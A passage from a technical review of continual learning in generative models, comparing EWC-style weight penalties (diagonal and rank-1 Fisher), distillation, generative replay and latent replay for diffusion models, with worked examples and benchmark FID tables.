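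Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prefer the sampled version. It matches the true curvature whenever the network's output is linear in the weights, while the empirical version matches it only when the exponential of the negative loss is linear in the weights, which is a much less natural condition.

### One hundred weights and one steep direction

Suppose that task A again depends only on the sum of the weights, as in the earlier two-weight example, but that there are now 100 of them and every entry of the Fisher matrix is 1. For a change $\delta$, the true squared cost is

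$$\delta^\top F \delta = \left( \sum_i \delta_i \right)^2$$

while the diagonal approximation gives $\sum_i \delta_i^2$. Moving every weight up by 0.1 changes the sum by 10, so the true cost is 100, but the diagonal gives $100 \times 0.01 = 1$. Moving half the weights up by 0.1 and the other half down by 0.1 leaves the sum unchanged and costs nothing, but the diagonal again gives 1.

The diagonal penalty is the same for these two moves because it depends only on the size of each weight's change. Multiplying the penalty strength by 100 raises the penalty to 100 for both, which is correct for the harmful move but stops the network from making the harmless one.

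Most new tasks require a mix of harmful and harmless changes. Suppose the best weights for task B have the first 50 raised by 0.2 and the rest unchanged, which is the sum of the two moves above. Let task B's loss be half the squared distance to those weights, which is 1.00 before training starts, and let task A's loss be half the true squared cost.

| Training on task B | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|
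| Plain fine-tuning | 50.00 | 0.00 |
| Diagonal penalty, λ = 1 | 12.50 | 0.25 |
| Diagonal penalty, λ = 10 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Diagonal penalty, λ = 100 | 0.005 | 0.98 |
| Full Fisher matrix, λ = 1 | 0.005 | 0.49 |

With the full matrix, the network makes the harmless half of the change and not the harmful half. With the diagonal, it cannot make one half without the other. At λ = 100, the diagonal protects task A as well as the full matrix does, but the network learns almost nothing of task B. The diagonal's lowest total loss is 0.98, at λ = 50, twice the total for the full matrix.

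If training on task A moved all the weights by the same distance, SI at $c = 1$ applies the same penalty as EWC at λ = 100, so it blocks the harmless move, as it did with two weights. Zenke and colleagues welcomed the case where the loss is steep in only one direction, because the flat directions leave room for later tasks. But a separate penalty on each weight also restricts movement in those flat directions.

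In *Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations*, Heckel (2021) studied linear classifiers that learn two tasks in sequence, where each class is a cloud of points around its own centre. Heckel proved that for some pairs of tasks, every value of the penalty strength λ gives EWC an error rate at least 1.5 times the best possible, even with unlimited data.

EWC can still work well when its diagonal approximates the curvature poorly. Heckel's network for permuted MNIST had 397,510 weights. He built its curvature matrix from 60,000 images, so by his count it has at most 60,000 steep directions, while the diagonal penalizes movement in all 397,510. EWC still came close to joint training after ten shuffles. He explains this with a second theorem, for the case where every input feature is equally informative. The diagonal penalty is then the same on every weight, and changing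 its strength moves the solution from one task's classifier towards the other's. An intermediate strength gives the ideal mixture.

The advantage disappeared when Heckel used a smaller model with 4,704 adjustable weights, and EWC did much worse than joint training on the same shuffled digits. A penalty that stored 400 random combinations of the old gradients for each task, which preserved information about how weights interact, came close to joint training. On class-incremental split MNIST, where EWC failed as usual, this penalty nearly matched joint training with 100 stored combinations.

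A better curvature estimate was enough in Heckel's model, without any replay. But that model is linear in its weights and was trained with squared error, so its loss is exactly quadratic and a good enough matrix describes it everywhere. The loss of a diffusion network is quadratic only close to the old weights. Heckel's method also needs far more memory than EWC, storing 100 or 400 numbers per weight for every task.

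### Gradients that point the same way

Wang and colleagues argue that the Fisher matrix of a diffusion model looks much like the matrix of ones. They call it approximately rank-1, meaning nearly all the steepness lies along a single direction $u$ and the matrix is close to a multiple of $u u^\top$.

Their argument starts from the late timesteps. When the input $x_t$ is almost all noise, the best guess at the noise is the input itself, slightly rescaled. The network then only has to copy its input, and Wang and colleagues assume that it does this in a roughly linear way, as $A x_t$ for some matrix $A$ that depends on the weights. If the ideal map is $\gamma I$, a rescaled copy, every training example pushes $A$ towards the same target. The gradients of different examples then differ in length but share a direction, $g = c(x_t)\, v$, and the Fisher matrix is

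$$F = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top] = \mathbb{E}[c(x_t)^2]\; v v^\top$$

To test this, they trained a U-Net on MNIST that was small enough for its full Fisher matrix to fit in a graphics card's memory. They computed gradients for 1,024 noisy images at each of nine timesteps, from 100 to 900. Most gradients did line up with their average, especially at the middle and late timesteps, and the averages at different timesteps also pointed in similar directions.

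They then measured the matrix's eigenvalues, which give the steepness along its principal directions. The second eigenvalue was always well below the first. The ratio of the second to the first was lowest at timestep 700, at 0.022, so the loss there was about 45 times as steep along the main direction as along the next one.

The error of each approximation is its distance from the full matrix, as a fraction of that matrix's overall size. The diagonal approximation had an error near 1.0 at every timestep, about the same as an approximation of all zeros. The rank-1 approximation had a much lower error at the middle and late timesteps.

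The structure seems to depend on the loss. In late timesteps, the largest eigenvalue accounted for about 99% of the sum of all eigenvalues. In a variational autoencoder, whose loss adds a second term to the squared error, its share was only about 50%. When Wang and colleagues shrank the second term by a factor of 1,000, that share rose to about 85%.

Their method, rank-1 EWC, replaces the diagonal with the average gradient. With $\mu_k$ as the average gradient on task $k$ and $\theta_k$ as the weights at the end of that task, the network minimizes

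$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_k c_k \left( \mu_k^\top (\theta - \theta_k) \right)^2 \qquad\qquad c_k = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(\mu_k^\top g)^2\right]}{\lVert \mu_k \rVert^4}$$

In the 100-weight case, if every old example has a gradient of 1 for every weight, this gives the two moves their correct penalties of 100 and 0.

The rank-1 penalty requires storing a separate average gradient for every task, because the sum of several rank-1 matrices is generally not rank-1. Diagonal penalties can be merged into one, as in online EWC. Wang and colleagues describe the rank-1 penalty as needing no more resources than the diagonal one, which is true only if each old task keeps its own diagonal penalty.

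### Results with and without replay

The tests of the penalty used four of the datasets in *CLoG*, split into the same numbers of tasks as in that paper, with all images at 32 by 32 pixels. The generator was a U-Net that took the class label as input and trained for 200 passes through each task's data (100 on ImageNet). The penalty strength was 15,000 throughout.

They also ran each penalty together with generative distillation, which trains the network to match its predecessor's noise predictions on generated images of the old classes. For this replay, they generated 5,000 images per old class, or 1,300 on ImageNet, roughly as many as the original datasets contain.

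Each cell gives the final FID and then the forgetting score, which is the average rise in FID since the network learned each task. Lower is better for both.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 2.6 | 5.7 | 23.3 | 11.7 |
| No penalty, no replay | 102.6 / 93.7 | 104.0 / 88.0 | 115.4 / 72.5 | 265.9 / 67.9 |
| Diagonal EWC | 62.2 / 51.1 | 99.9 / 81.7 | 128.6 / 74.4 | 86.1 / 34.2 |
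| Rank-1 EWC | 65.2 / 58.3 | 96.9 / 82.1 | 120.0 / 77.4 | 74.3 / 41.3 |
| Distillation alone | 10.1 / 2.3 | 19.1 / 3.9 | 61.2 / 16.6 | 69.0 / 46.2 |
| Distillation and diagonal EWC | 14.3 / 5.2 | 27.7 / 9.1 | 72.6 / 17.9 | 73.8 / 25.8 |
| Distillation and rank-1 EWC | 7.6 / 0.6 | 15.4 / 0.9 | 50.5 / 7.4 | 48.5 / 15.2 |

Without replay, rank-1 EWC's better curvature estimate made little difference. Its FID was slightly higher than diagonal EWC's on MNIST (65.2 against 62.2) and lower on the other three datasets, but only the improvement on ImageNet was clearly larger than the variation between runs. Its forgetting score was slightly worse on all four. On CIFAR-10, training with no penalty gave a better final FID than either method.

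Adding the rank-1 penalty to distillation improved the final FID on every dataset, for example from 10.1 to 7.6 on MNIST and from 69.0 to 48.5 on ImageNet, while adding the diagonal penalty made it worse on every dataset. The best combination was still far behind joint training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The forgetting score here averages over all tasks, including the last, so subtracting it from the final FID gives the average FID right after the network learned each task.

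| Average FID when learned | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no replay | 8.9 | 15.9 | 42.9 | 198.0 |
| Diagonal EWC | 11.1 | 18.2 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| Rank-1 EWC | 6.9 | 14.8 | 42.6 | 33.0 |
| Distillation alone | 7.8 | 15.2 | 44.6 | 22.8 |
| Distillation and diagonal EWC | 9.1 | 18.6 | 54.7 | 48.0 |
| Distillation and rank-1 EWC | 7.0 | 14.5 | 43.1 | 33.3 |

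On the three smaller datasets, the diagonal penalty made new tasks harder to learn and the rank-1 penalty didn't. This matches the 100-weight example, where the diagonal penalty discourages harmless changes. On CIFAR-10, the diagonal penalty worsened FID on each new task by about 11 points without reducing forgetting. With 20 tasks on ImageNet, even the rank-1 penalty made new tasks harder to learn, raising their FID from 22.8 with distillation alone to 33.3, but it reduced forgetting by more than that.

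The ImageNet run with no protection looks wrong. With nothing restraining it, the network should have learned each new task at least as well as the others did, but its FID averaged 198 on tasks it had just learned. *CLoG* reports about 32 for plain fine-tuning on a similar test. The run may have failed, so it is safer not to credit either penalty with the large improvement over its 265.9. Wang and colleagues give no error bars for the unprotected runs.

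Their diagonal EWC also did better on MNIST than the one in *CLoG*, but the two groups used different code and different strengths. A strength of 15,000 is higher than any that *CLoG* tried, which fits the suspicion that its search didn't go high enough.

Using the same λ for both penalties weakens the comparison because it doesn't make them equally strong. In the 100-weight example, the rank-1 penalty resists the harmful move 100 times as strongly as the diagonal penalty does at equal λ. Wang and colleagues report no other strengths, so a better-tuned diagonal penalty might have closed some of the gap, though probably not all of it. The diagonal penalty was already slowing the network's learning, so a higher strength would have slowed it further, and a lower one would have brought the results closer to those of distillation alone.

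Replay accounts for most of the improvement and most of the computing time. On ImageNet, training took about 24 hours with the rank-1 penalty alone, 64 hours with distillation alone and 70 hours with both.

### Tasks whose good solutions do not overlap

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results without replay to a different problem, which accurate curvature doesn't solve. EWC needs the new task to have a good solution near the old weights, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected large networks to have one. But a large network can also have many separate regions of weights that suit each task. If the new task leads the network to a different region from the one where it learned the old task, a penalty centred on the old weights can't keep it good at both.

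An example with one weight shows the difference from the problem of shape. Let task A have two equally good solutions, at 0 and at 2, and let task B have one, at 2:

$$L_A = \theta^2 (\theta - 2)^2 \qquad\qquad L_B = 4(\theta - 2)^2$$

Training on task A happened to end at $\theta = 0$, where the curvature of its loss is 8. The diagonal approximation is exact because there is only one weight. At the theoretical strength of λ = 1, EWC stops at $\theta = 1$, halfway between the two solutions and at the top of the hump in task A's loss. At λ = 10, the weight stays near 0 and task B's loss falls only from 16 to 13.2. Training on both tasks together moves the weight to 2, where both losses are zero.

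The penalty misses this point because its parabola describes task A only near 0 and holds no information about the second solution. Replay does, because it measures task A's loss wherever the weights go. (Plain fine-tuning also ends at 2 here, but only because task B's solution happens to suit task A.)

Wang, Gupta and MacLellan (2026), in *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner*, describe the same problem by rewriting the penalty as a limit:

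$$\min_\theta\, L_B(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k (\theta - \theta_k)^\top F_k\, (\theta - \theta_k) \le r$$

The network can move only within a trust region, a region of size $r$ around its old solutions, so it can't learn a new task whose solutions all lie outside that region. In this account, replay pulls the network towards weights that suit every task, and the penalty then stops it drifting as errors in the replayed images build up. In experiments on image generation and robot control, combining replay with the rank-1 penalty gave the best final performance, ahead of either alone.

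The evidence that the tasks' solutions don't overlap is weaker than the evidence that the penalty has the wrong shape. Joint training reached an FID of 23.3 on CIFAR-10, so some set of weights suits all the tasks, though nobody has shown how far it lies from the weights at which each task ended. Rank-1 EWC learned new tasks on CIFAR-10 as well as training with no penalty did (42.6 against 42.9), so it forgot because the penalty wasn't restraining it. Wang and colleagues instead infer from the high forgetting that the penalty was pulling the network towards its old weights and away from the new task's, but a network in that position should learn new tasks badly.

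A strength that was too low would have the same effect. So would a penalty on too few directions, since each old task contributes only one constraint to a network with many weights. Raising λ gradually without replay would help distinguish these explanations. If forgetting fell and the network still learned, the tasks' solutions overlap and the original strength was too low. If the network stopped learning before it stopped forgetting, the solutions probably don't overlap. If neither learning nor forgetting changed much, the weights were moving in directions the penalty doesn't constrain.

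### How far the rank-1 result reaches

The average gradient is an odd choice of direction for a fully trained network. At an exact minimum of the old loss, the average gradient is zero. The penalty itself wouldn't vanish, because $c_k$ grows as $\mu_k$ shrinks. With $\hat u$ as the unit vector along $\mu_k$, each term equals

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat u^\top g)^2\right] \left(\hat u^\top (\theta - \theta_k)\right)^2$$

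so its size stays finite. But the direction $\hat u$ would then depend on whatever small slope was left when training stopped. Real training never reaches an exact minimum, and the gains in the table suggest that the leftover slope is useful. It's less clear that they come from the rank-1 structure.

They might have a simpler explanation. To first order, $\mu_k^\top(\theta - \theta_k)$ is the change in the old task's average loss, so the penalty discourages any change in that loss, including a decrease. Penalizing this change would be reasonable even if the Fisher matrix were far from rank-1.

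Another test gives evidence against the idea that the penalty works by approximating the matrix. Wang and colleagues also built approximations with two to five directions, estimated with an iterative method. These should do at least as well as a single direction, but they did worse. On CIFAR-10 with distillation, the final FID was between 55.6 and 60.4, compared with 50.5 for the average gradient. They attribute this to the iterative method, which may not have converged. The average gradient may also be a better direction to protect than the steepest one.

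The proof that the gradients align has a gap. For a linear map $A x$, the gradient with respect to $A$ is proportional to $(A - \gamma I)\, x x^\top$. The proof replaces $x x^\top$ with the number $\lVert x \rVert^2$, which makes all the gradients parallel but is invalid for a general weight matrix. Under the exact formula, orthogonal inputs give orthogonal gradients, and two samples of pure noise are nearly orthogonal.

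The conclusion may still hold for a convolutional network. The network applies the same small filter at every position, so each gradient sums $x x^\top$ over about a thousand patches of a 32 by 32 image. For noise, that sum is close to the same multiple of $I$ for every image, so the gradients line up. If this is the reason, the structure may be weaker in networks that share weights less. This possibility is also a reason to trust the measurements more than the proof.

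The linearity assumption has some independent support. *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* (Wang and Vastola, 2025) found that a linear component dominates what trained diffusion models compute, and that a formula based on it can replace the first 20% to 30% of the sampling steps with no loss of quality. But this finding concerns how the output depends on the image, while the rank-1 argument needs the gradients with respect to the weights to align. A network can be linear in its input without its weight gradients aligning.

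Wang and colleagues build one penalty from all timesteps together, reasoning that the matrices for most timesteps are close to rank-1. But the eigenvalues shrink as the timestep rises, so the low timesteps, where the alignment is less clear, contribute most to the averaged matrix. The ratio of the second eigenvalue to the first was just under 0.4 at timestep 100, compared with 0.022 at timestep 700. The model also settles the fine detail of an image at these low timesteps.

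The diagonal's error of nearly 1.0 sounds damning, but it adds little to the finding that the matrix is close to rank-1. Any rank-1 matrix spread evenly over $n$ weights gives the diagonal a relative error of

$$\sqrt{1 - 1/n}$$

The diagonal approximation of a matrix of ones has an error of 0.995 with 100 weights and 0.9999995 with a million. A large error also doesn't explain why EWC should work worse on diffusion models than on classifiers, since the diagonal approximation was also poor for Heckel's permuted MNIST network and EWC worked well on it.

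Wang and colleagues checked the eigenvalues only on MNIST, in three U-Nets with at most 16 channels per block. The structure became sharper as the networks grew, and they expect it to hold even better in large models, though that is a long extrapolation from networks this small. They say the linearity assumption is the main thing to test on other architectures, and suspect it is more likely to hold in U-Nets because skip connections carry information past some of the nonlinear layers. The continual-learning tests used only 32-by-32 images and generators trained from scratch, so they don't show how the results would carry over to a large pretrained model such as Stable Diffusion. Lead author Zekun Wang said in a 2026 Georgia Tech news article, *Researchers Discover New Solution to Improve AI Memory*, that it was still unclear how the theory would apply to transformer-based language models.

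## Distillation in diffusion models: old outputs need old inputs

Distillation is an obvious alternative to the weight penalties that failed on diffusion models, because it compares outputs directly and doesn't depend on how well a matrix describes the old loss around one set of weights. However, LwF compares outputs on the new task's images, which is why it fails for a generator.

### Matching noise predictions

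A diffusion model's output is a list of real numbers, not a set of class probabilities. Squared error therefore replaces LwF's softened cross-entropy, and there is no temperature to choose. With $\epsilon_{\text{old}}$ as a frozen copy of the network from before the new task, the direct translation of LwF minimizes

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2\right]$$

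where $x_t$ is a noised image from the new task in both terms.

The two terms train the same output on the same input. LwF's classifier had one output layer for the old classes and another for the new ones, so it could satisfy both losses at once. A noise predictor has only one output. If $\epsilon_{\text{new}}$ is the best prediction for the new data alone, the prediction that minimizes the sum is an average:

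$$\epsilon^* = \frac{\epsilon_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, \epsilon_{\text{old}}}{1 + \lambda}$$

Suppose the "images" are single numbers. The old task contains only the value −1 and the new task only the value 1. Every noise prediction implies an estimate of the clean value. The old network's estimate is −1 for any noisy input, and the best estimate for the new data is 1. With $\lambda = 1$, the distilled network's estimate is 0 at every timestep, so it generates zeros, which are in neither task. Changing $\lambda$ moves the output between −1 and 1, but no value lets the network generate both.

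Joint training does let the network generate both. If the noisy input is $x_t = a x_0 + s \epsilon$, the best estimate for an equal mixture of the two tasks is $\tanh(a x_t / s^2)$, which is close to 0 while the input is mostly noise and moves to −1 or 1 as the noise is removed. In *Trajectory Replay*, Palma, Jones and colleagues (2026) prove the general version for flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models and carry noise to data along a continuous path. The best joint model averages the two tasks' predictions, weighting each by how likely the noisy image is under that task. The joint model should therefore follow the old network on noisy images from the old task and learn something new on the rest. Distillation on new images does nearly the opposite, since it pulls the network towards its old predictions on the images where those predictions have to change.

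Labels don't solve the problem. A label-conditioned network can give different outputs for "bag" and "trousers", but a batch of new images contains only new labels. The old network never trained on those labels, so its outputs for them aren't worth preserving.

Classifiers suffer less from this because they can reuse features across tasks. A bird photo activates many of the edge and texture detectors that the network uses to recognize scenes, so holding the scene outputs fixed on bird photos preserves some of its ability to recognize scenes. To draw trousers, a diffusion model starts from noise and passes through a blurry outline of trousers, then nearly finished trousers with a little noise left. No noised picture of a bag looks like those later stages, so a loss on bags barely constrains the model's outputs there.

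### Distillation in the CLoG benchmark

Zhang and colleagues tested distillation on their diffusion models by adding the squared difference between the old and new networks' outputs to the ordinary loss. The table gives the final FID, followed by separate measures of learning and forgetting, as before.

| Dataset | Plain fine-tuning, final | Distillation, final | Plain fine-tuning, when learned | Distillation, when learned | Distillation, later rise |
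|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 115 | 150 | 4 | 93 | 71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 140 | 234 | 9 | 187 | 58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 116 | 162 | 30 | 148 | 17 |
| ImageNet-1k | 91 | 108 | 32 | 83 | 26 |
| Flowers | 103 | 177 | 74 | 149 | 35 |
| Birds | 99 | 181 | 93 | 168 | 15 |
| Cars | 43 | 103 | 41 | 120 | −18 |

Distillation did worse than plain fine-tuning on all seven datasets. It reduced forgetting where there was a lot of it (on CIFAR-10, the later rise was 17 instead of 107), but the network learned the new tasks very badly, as the averaging formula predicts.

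The gap is suspiciously large, though. As with MAS, distillation at a low enough strength should match plain fine-tuning, and the lowest strength in the search was surely low enough, because both terms of the loss are in the same units. It is safer to conclude that distillation on new images doesn't help than that it must do this much harm.

On StyleGAN2, distillation scored about the same as plain fine-tuning (55 for distillation against 61 for fine-tuning on MNIST, and 106 against 103 on CIFAR-10). A GAN's generator takes only random numbers and a label as input, so there are no noised images to mismatch.

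Distillation also made little difference when the benchmark customized Stable Diffusion. It raised the final score by 0.2 points with DreamBooth and 0.15 with Custom Diffusion, both less than the variation between runs. LwF did better in Guo and Jin's test, where it cut forgetting by about a quarter. But their model had already learned what people and pets look like, and a half-noised photo of one person resembles a half-noised photo of another, so the new inputs covered more of the old path. Customization also often includes some replay by default. In the CLoG runs, both methods trained on 200 pictures of the general category, such as "dog", that the original model had generated.

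### Forgetting at late timesteps

The overlap between old and new inputs depends on the timestep. On the usual schedule, the noising formula at timestep 50 multiplies the image by about 0.99 and the noise by 0.17, so a bag is still recognizable. At timestep 700 the factors are about 0.08 and 1.0, and noised bags and noised trousers are almost indistinguishable. Plain fine-tuning should therefore do most of its damage at late timesteps, where the new task retrains the network on inputs that the old task also uses.

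In *Exploring Continual Learning of Diffusion Models*, Zając, Deja and colleagues (2023) trained a diffusion model on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST in five tasks of two classes each, with the task number as an extra input, and tracked the loss on the first task. Under plain fine-tuning, the loss hardly changed at timestep 50 but rose substantially at timestep 700. The model could still clean up a slightly noisy picture of an old class, but it could no longer generate one from noise.

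This makes the likelihood, a standard score for generative models, a poor measure of forgetting. Early timesteps contribute most of the likelihood, so it barely fell even when the model generated only classes from the last task. On MNIST, it showed far less forgetting for plain fine-tuning than for a version of replay that kept generating the old digits (a loss of 0.10 bits per pixel value against 0.72).

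The table gives the final FID and its average rise since the model learned each task.

| Method | MNIST, final | MNIST, rise | Fashion-MNIST, final | Fashion-MNIST, rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 62.0 | 55.6 | 107.5 | 94.6 |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 46.0 | 13.1 | 95.5 | −1.8 |
| Stored images, full weight | 15.6 | 10.6 | 31.3 | 19.3 |
| Stored images, weight 0.01 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 18.3 | 5.4 |
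| Generated images | 10.4 | 5.4 | 31.6 | 19.6 |

The equal penalty beat plain fine-tuning here, unlike in CLoG, but it made the model worse at learning new tasks. Average FID on a just-learned task was 33 with the penalty and 6 with plain fine-tuning on MNIST, and 97 and 13 on Fashion-MNIST.

Replay of stored images had the opposite weakness. With 200 stored images per task, the network memorized them at timestep 50, where its loss on those images fell while its loss on other images of the same classes rose. It did not overfit at timestep 700. Zając and colleagues suggest that heavy noise prevents memorization by making every copy of an image different, and that memorizing at early timesteps can reduce the loss more because the loss there is larger. Cutting the weight of the replay loss to 0.01 removed most of the overfitting.

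### How errors build up in generative replay

Generative replay supplies old inputs without storing any data. Before each new task, it freezes a copy of the generator, which then produces images of the old classes. The network trains on these and the new images, learning to predict the fresh noise added to each.

Sampling errors compound across tasks because each network learns the old classes only from its predecessor's output. In the earlier single-number example, if a fast sampler returns values 20% too close to zero, the first network learns −1 but produces −0.8. The second trains on −0.8 and produces −0.64. By the fifth task, the network has learned −0.41 and cannot recover the original value of −1.

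The size of the error depends on how many steps the old network takes to generate an image. The original sampler of Ho and colleagues takes 1,000. A faster one called DDIM can take ten or fewer, but its images are blurrier. *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation* (Masip, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2023) used DDIM with two steps on Fashion-MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10, again with five tasks of two classes. The model received no label or task number. On Fashion-MNIST, generative replay had a final FID of 211.8, against 68.8 for plain fine-tuning. With 100 steps its FID fell to 57.5, but on CIFAR-10 it was still worse than plain fine-tuning even with 100 steps (66.5 against 55.8). Zając and colleagues used the original sampler, which probably explains why generated images worked so much better in their experiments.

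Generative replay also damaged the images differently from plain fine-tuning, after which a model can't start an old image. Masip and colleagues could still recognize the silhouette of a T-shirt after generative replay, but the detail was gone. Blurry replayed images have roughly the right shape, so training on them does little harm at late timesteps, but at early timesteps it teaches the network to finish an image without detail.

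A network's images can lose variety as well as sharpness. *GUIDE* (2024) examined a class-conditioned diffusion model that learned CIFAR-100 in five tasks. After the second task, it still generated apples with ordinary shapes and plain backgrounds, but no longer the rarer ones with complex backgrounds. Its coverage of the real images shrank from task to task. If such a model supplies the replay images, the next model won't be trained on the rarer apples. *On the Dangers of Bootstrapping Generation for Continual Learning and Beyond* (2025) reports that even the best replay systems degrade systematically when they reuse synthetic data over time.

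Generative replay also needs a good generator. In the CLoG diffusion tests, it improved on plain fine-tuning for the three datasets of small images, with the largest gain on Fashion-MNIST (35 against 140). On cars, with only 600 images per task, it did much worse than fine-tuning (262 against 43), because the model could not learn to generate convincing cars from so few examples and then trained on its own poor outputs.

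### Generative distillation

Masip and colleagues repaired the method by combining generated inputs with LwF's kind of target. For each batch of new images, training does the following:

1. The frozen old network generates an equal number of images from pure noise, using a few DDIM steps.
2. The procedure picks a random timestep for each generated image and adds the matching amount of fresh noise.
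3. Both the old network and the current one predict the noise in the result.
4. The loss is the squared difference between the two predictions, added to the ordinary loss on the new images.

On task $i$, the total is

$$L = \frac{1}{i}\, L_{\text{new}} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{i}\right) \lambda\, L_{\text{distil}}$$

so the old tasks gain weight as they accumulate.

The only change from generative replay is the target in step 4. Replay uses the noise added in step 2, and removing that noise gives back the blurry generated image. Here the target is the old network's prediction, which points towards what the network learned from sharper data. In the example with single numbers, the old network generates −0.8, but when it denoises a noisy −0.8 it still outputs −1, so its successor learns −1. The generated image only has to be near the old data, because the network's prediction corrects the remaining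 difference. A real network is less reliable on blurry inputs than this idealized one, so some error remains.

Masip and colleagues also tried two kinds of input that take less computation: the new task's noised images, as in LwF, and pure noise at every timestep. The table shows final results averaged over three runs. The class-mix error measures how far the shares of the ten classes among the generated images are from the correct shares, so zero is perfect.

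| Method | Fashion-MNIST, FID | Fashion-MNIST, class-mix error | CIFAR-10, FID | CIFAR-10, class-mix error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 15.5 | 0.08 | 31.9 | 0.12 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 68.8 | 4.82 | 55.8 | 1.14 |
| Generative replay | 211.8 | 3.39 | 96.4 | 0.74 |
| Distillation on new images | 65.0 | 0.37 | 62.1 | 0.49 |
| Distillation on pure noise | 38.9 | 0.85 | 51.4 | 0.75 |
| Generative distillation | 23.5 | 0.25 | 42.3 | 0.15 |

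Distillation on the new images did not clearly improve FID over plain fine-tuning on Fashion-MNIST, and it was worse on CIFAR-10. Its images were better spread across the classes than those from plain fine-tuning, but they accumulated more artefacts with every task. Using generated images as inputs, with the same kind of target, cut FID by almost two thirds on Fashion-MNIST and by a third on CIFAR-10. This is the most direct evidence that the inputs were the problem.

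Pure noise worked surprisingly well for an input that contains no image. Zając and colleagues found that most forgetting happens at late timesteps, where real inputs are nearly pure noise. This may explain the result, since matching the old network on noise protects the steps that plain fine-tuning damages most. Pure noise can't protect the later stages of generating an old class, which use earlier timesteps, and the model still generated too many images from the latest task.

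Masip and colleagues sampled timesteps uniformly, but early timesteps can still dominate the distillation loss because errors in noise prediction are larger there, even though forgetting is mild. Palma and colleagues prove that reweighting the timesteps does not change the best possible solution if the network is flexible enough to reach it. A real network has to trade off accuracy between timesteps, so extra weight on the late ones might help it keep more of the old tasks.

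The experiments have some limits. Masip and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by running the whole Fashion-MNIST task sequence with 13 different values, though the chosen value also worked on CIFAR-10. All images were 32 by 32 pixels. On CIFAR-10, a classifier that learned the old classes only from the model's generated images reached 31% accuracy, against 77% with real data, so the generated images were still a poor substitute. The method has also worked for Wang and colleagues, who got their best results by adding a rank-1 penalty to it.

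### What the repair costs

LwF was originally appealing because it needed only the new data and very little extra time, whereas generative distillation needs old inputs and must generate them at every training step.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST, time per step | CIFAR-10, time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 253 ms | 383 ms |
| Generative replay | 664 ms | 1,882 ms |
| Generative distillation | 748 ms | 1,993 ms |

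Generative distillation took three times as long as plain fine-tuning on Fashion-MNIST and five times as long on CIFAR-10. It also keeps a second copy of the network in memory. Almost all the extra time is taken up by generating the images. The distillation adds one pass through the old network, which takes about 110 ms on CIFAR-10.

Generating better inputs takes much more compute. With 100 DDIM steps instead of ten, generative distillation reached an FID of 30.5 on CIFAR-10, level with joint training. At 110 ms per pass, 100 steps would make each training step take about 12 seconds, roughly 30 times as long as plain fine-tuning. On short task sequences, the time saved over retraining on all the data can be small. In the CLoG runs on CIFAR-10, generative replay with 50 steps took 10.2 hours, compared with 3.2 for plain fine-tuning and 12.9 for joint training.

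Storing a few real images is a strong alternative to distillation when the problem setting allows it. Masip and colleagues found that storing 100 images matched generative distillation's FID on CIFAR-10, and storing 1,000 slightly beat it on Fashion-MNIST.

Palma and colleagues reduce the computation needed to generate inputs by running the old model from noise only to a random point along its path, then training the new model to match the old one there. On average this takes half as many steps as generating a complete image. The partly generated image is already a valid input, so the method also avoids adding noise to a flawed finished image. A faster version trains the model to jump directly to such points in a few network evaluations. They report better results than generative replay and distillation when a model learns image classes in sequence, and they also applied the method to models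 that predict how cells respond to drugs.

### Replaying compressed images

Text-to-image models offer another way to reduce the storage replay needs. In Stable Diffusion, a separate network compresses each 512 by 512 image into a latent, a grid of 16,384 numbers that takes a forty-eighth of the space, and the diffusion model learns to remove noise from the latent. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* (2025), a thesis, stored these latents and replayed them while Stable Diffusion learned a dog, a toy, a cat, a backpack and a plush animal in turn. Forgetting is the drop, in points, in similarity to the real object, and diversity is a score for the variety of the dog pictures after the last task.

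| Method | Storage | Forgetting | Diversity of dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | none | 16.2 | 1.13 |
| 10 stored images | 30 MB | 13.6 | 1.17 |
| 100 stored images | 300 MB | 7.3 | 1.34 |
| 480 stored latents | 30 MB | 4.8 | 1.66 |
| 4,800 stored latents | 300 MB | 2.2 | 1.80 |
| 480 latents, most similar chosen | 30 MB | 18.5 | 1.10 |

The latents look far better for the same storage, but the comparison is biased in their favour. Each object had only 8 to 15 photographs, so the first four had at most 60 in total, and a store of 480 latents could hold all of them several times over. This is close to joint training, which is why Zhang and colleagues left replay out of their own customization test. The thesis also counts 3 MB for each image, four times its size in uncompressed 8-bit colour.

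In the last row of the table, replaying the old latents that most resembled the current training images, instead of a random selection, caused more forgetting than plain fine-tuning. Old examples that look like the new task provide little information about the rest of the old task. New images make poor inputs for distillation for the same reason.

Raising the weight of the replay loss from 0.1 to 0.9 cut forgetting of old objects from 9.2 to 2.8 points, but it also lowered the score on the newest object from 79.6 to 72.2. Replaying stored latents instead of images saves space, but it does not satisfy a rule against keeping old images, because Stable Diffusion's decoder can turn a latent back into something close to the user's original photograph.

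## Where weight penalties help generators

EWC has protected generators from forgetting in several experiments, mostly when a large pretrained model needed only a small adjustment. Researchers have used it to teach Stable Diffusion new objects through low-rank adapters, to adapt a GAN to ten drawings, and to teach a language model Lithuanian.

### EWC on a low-rank adapter

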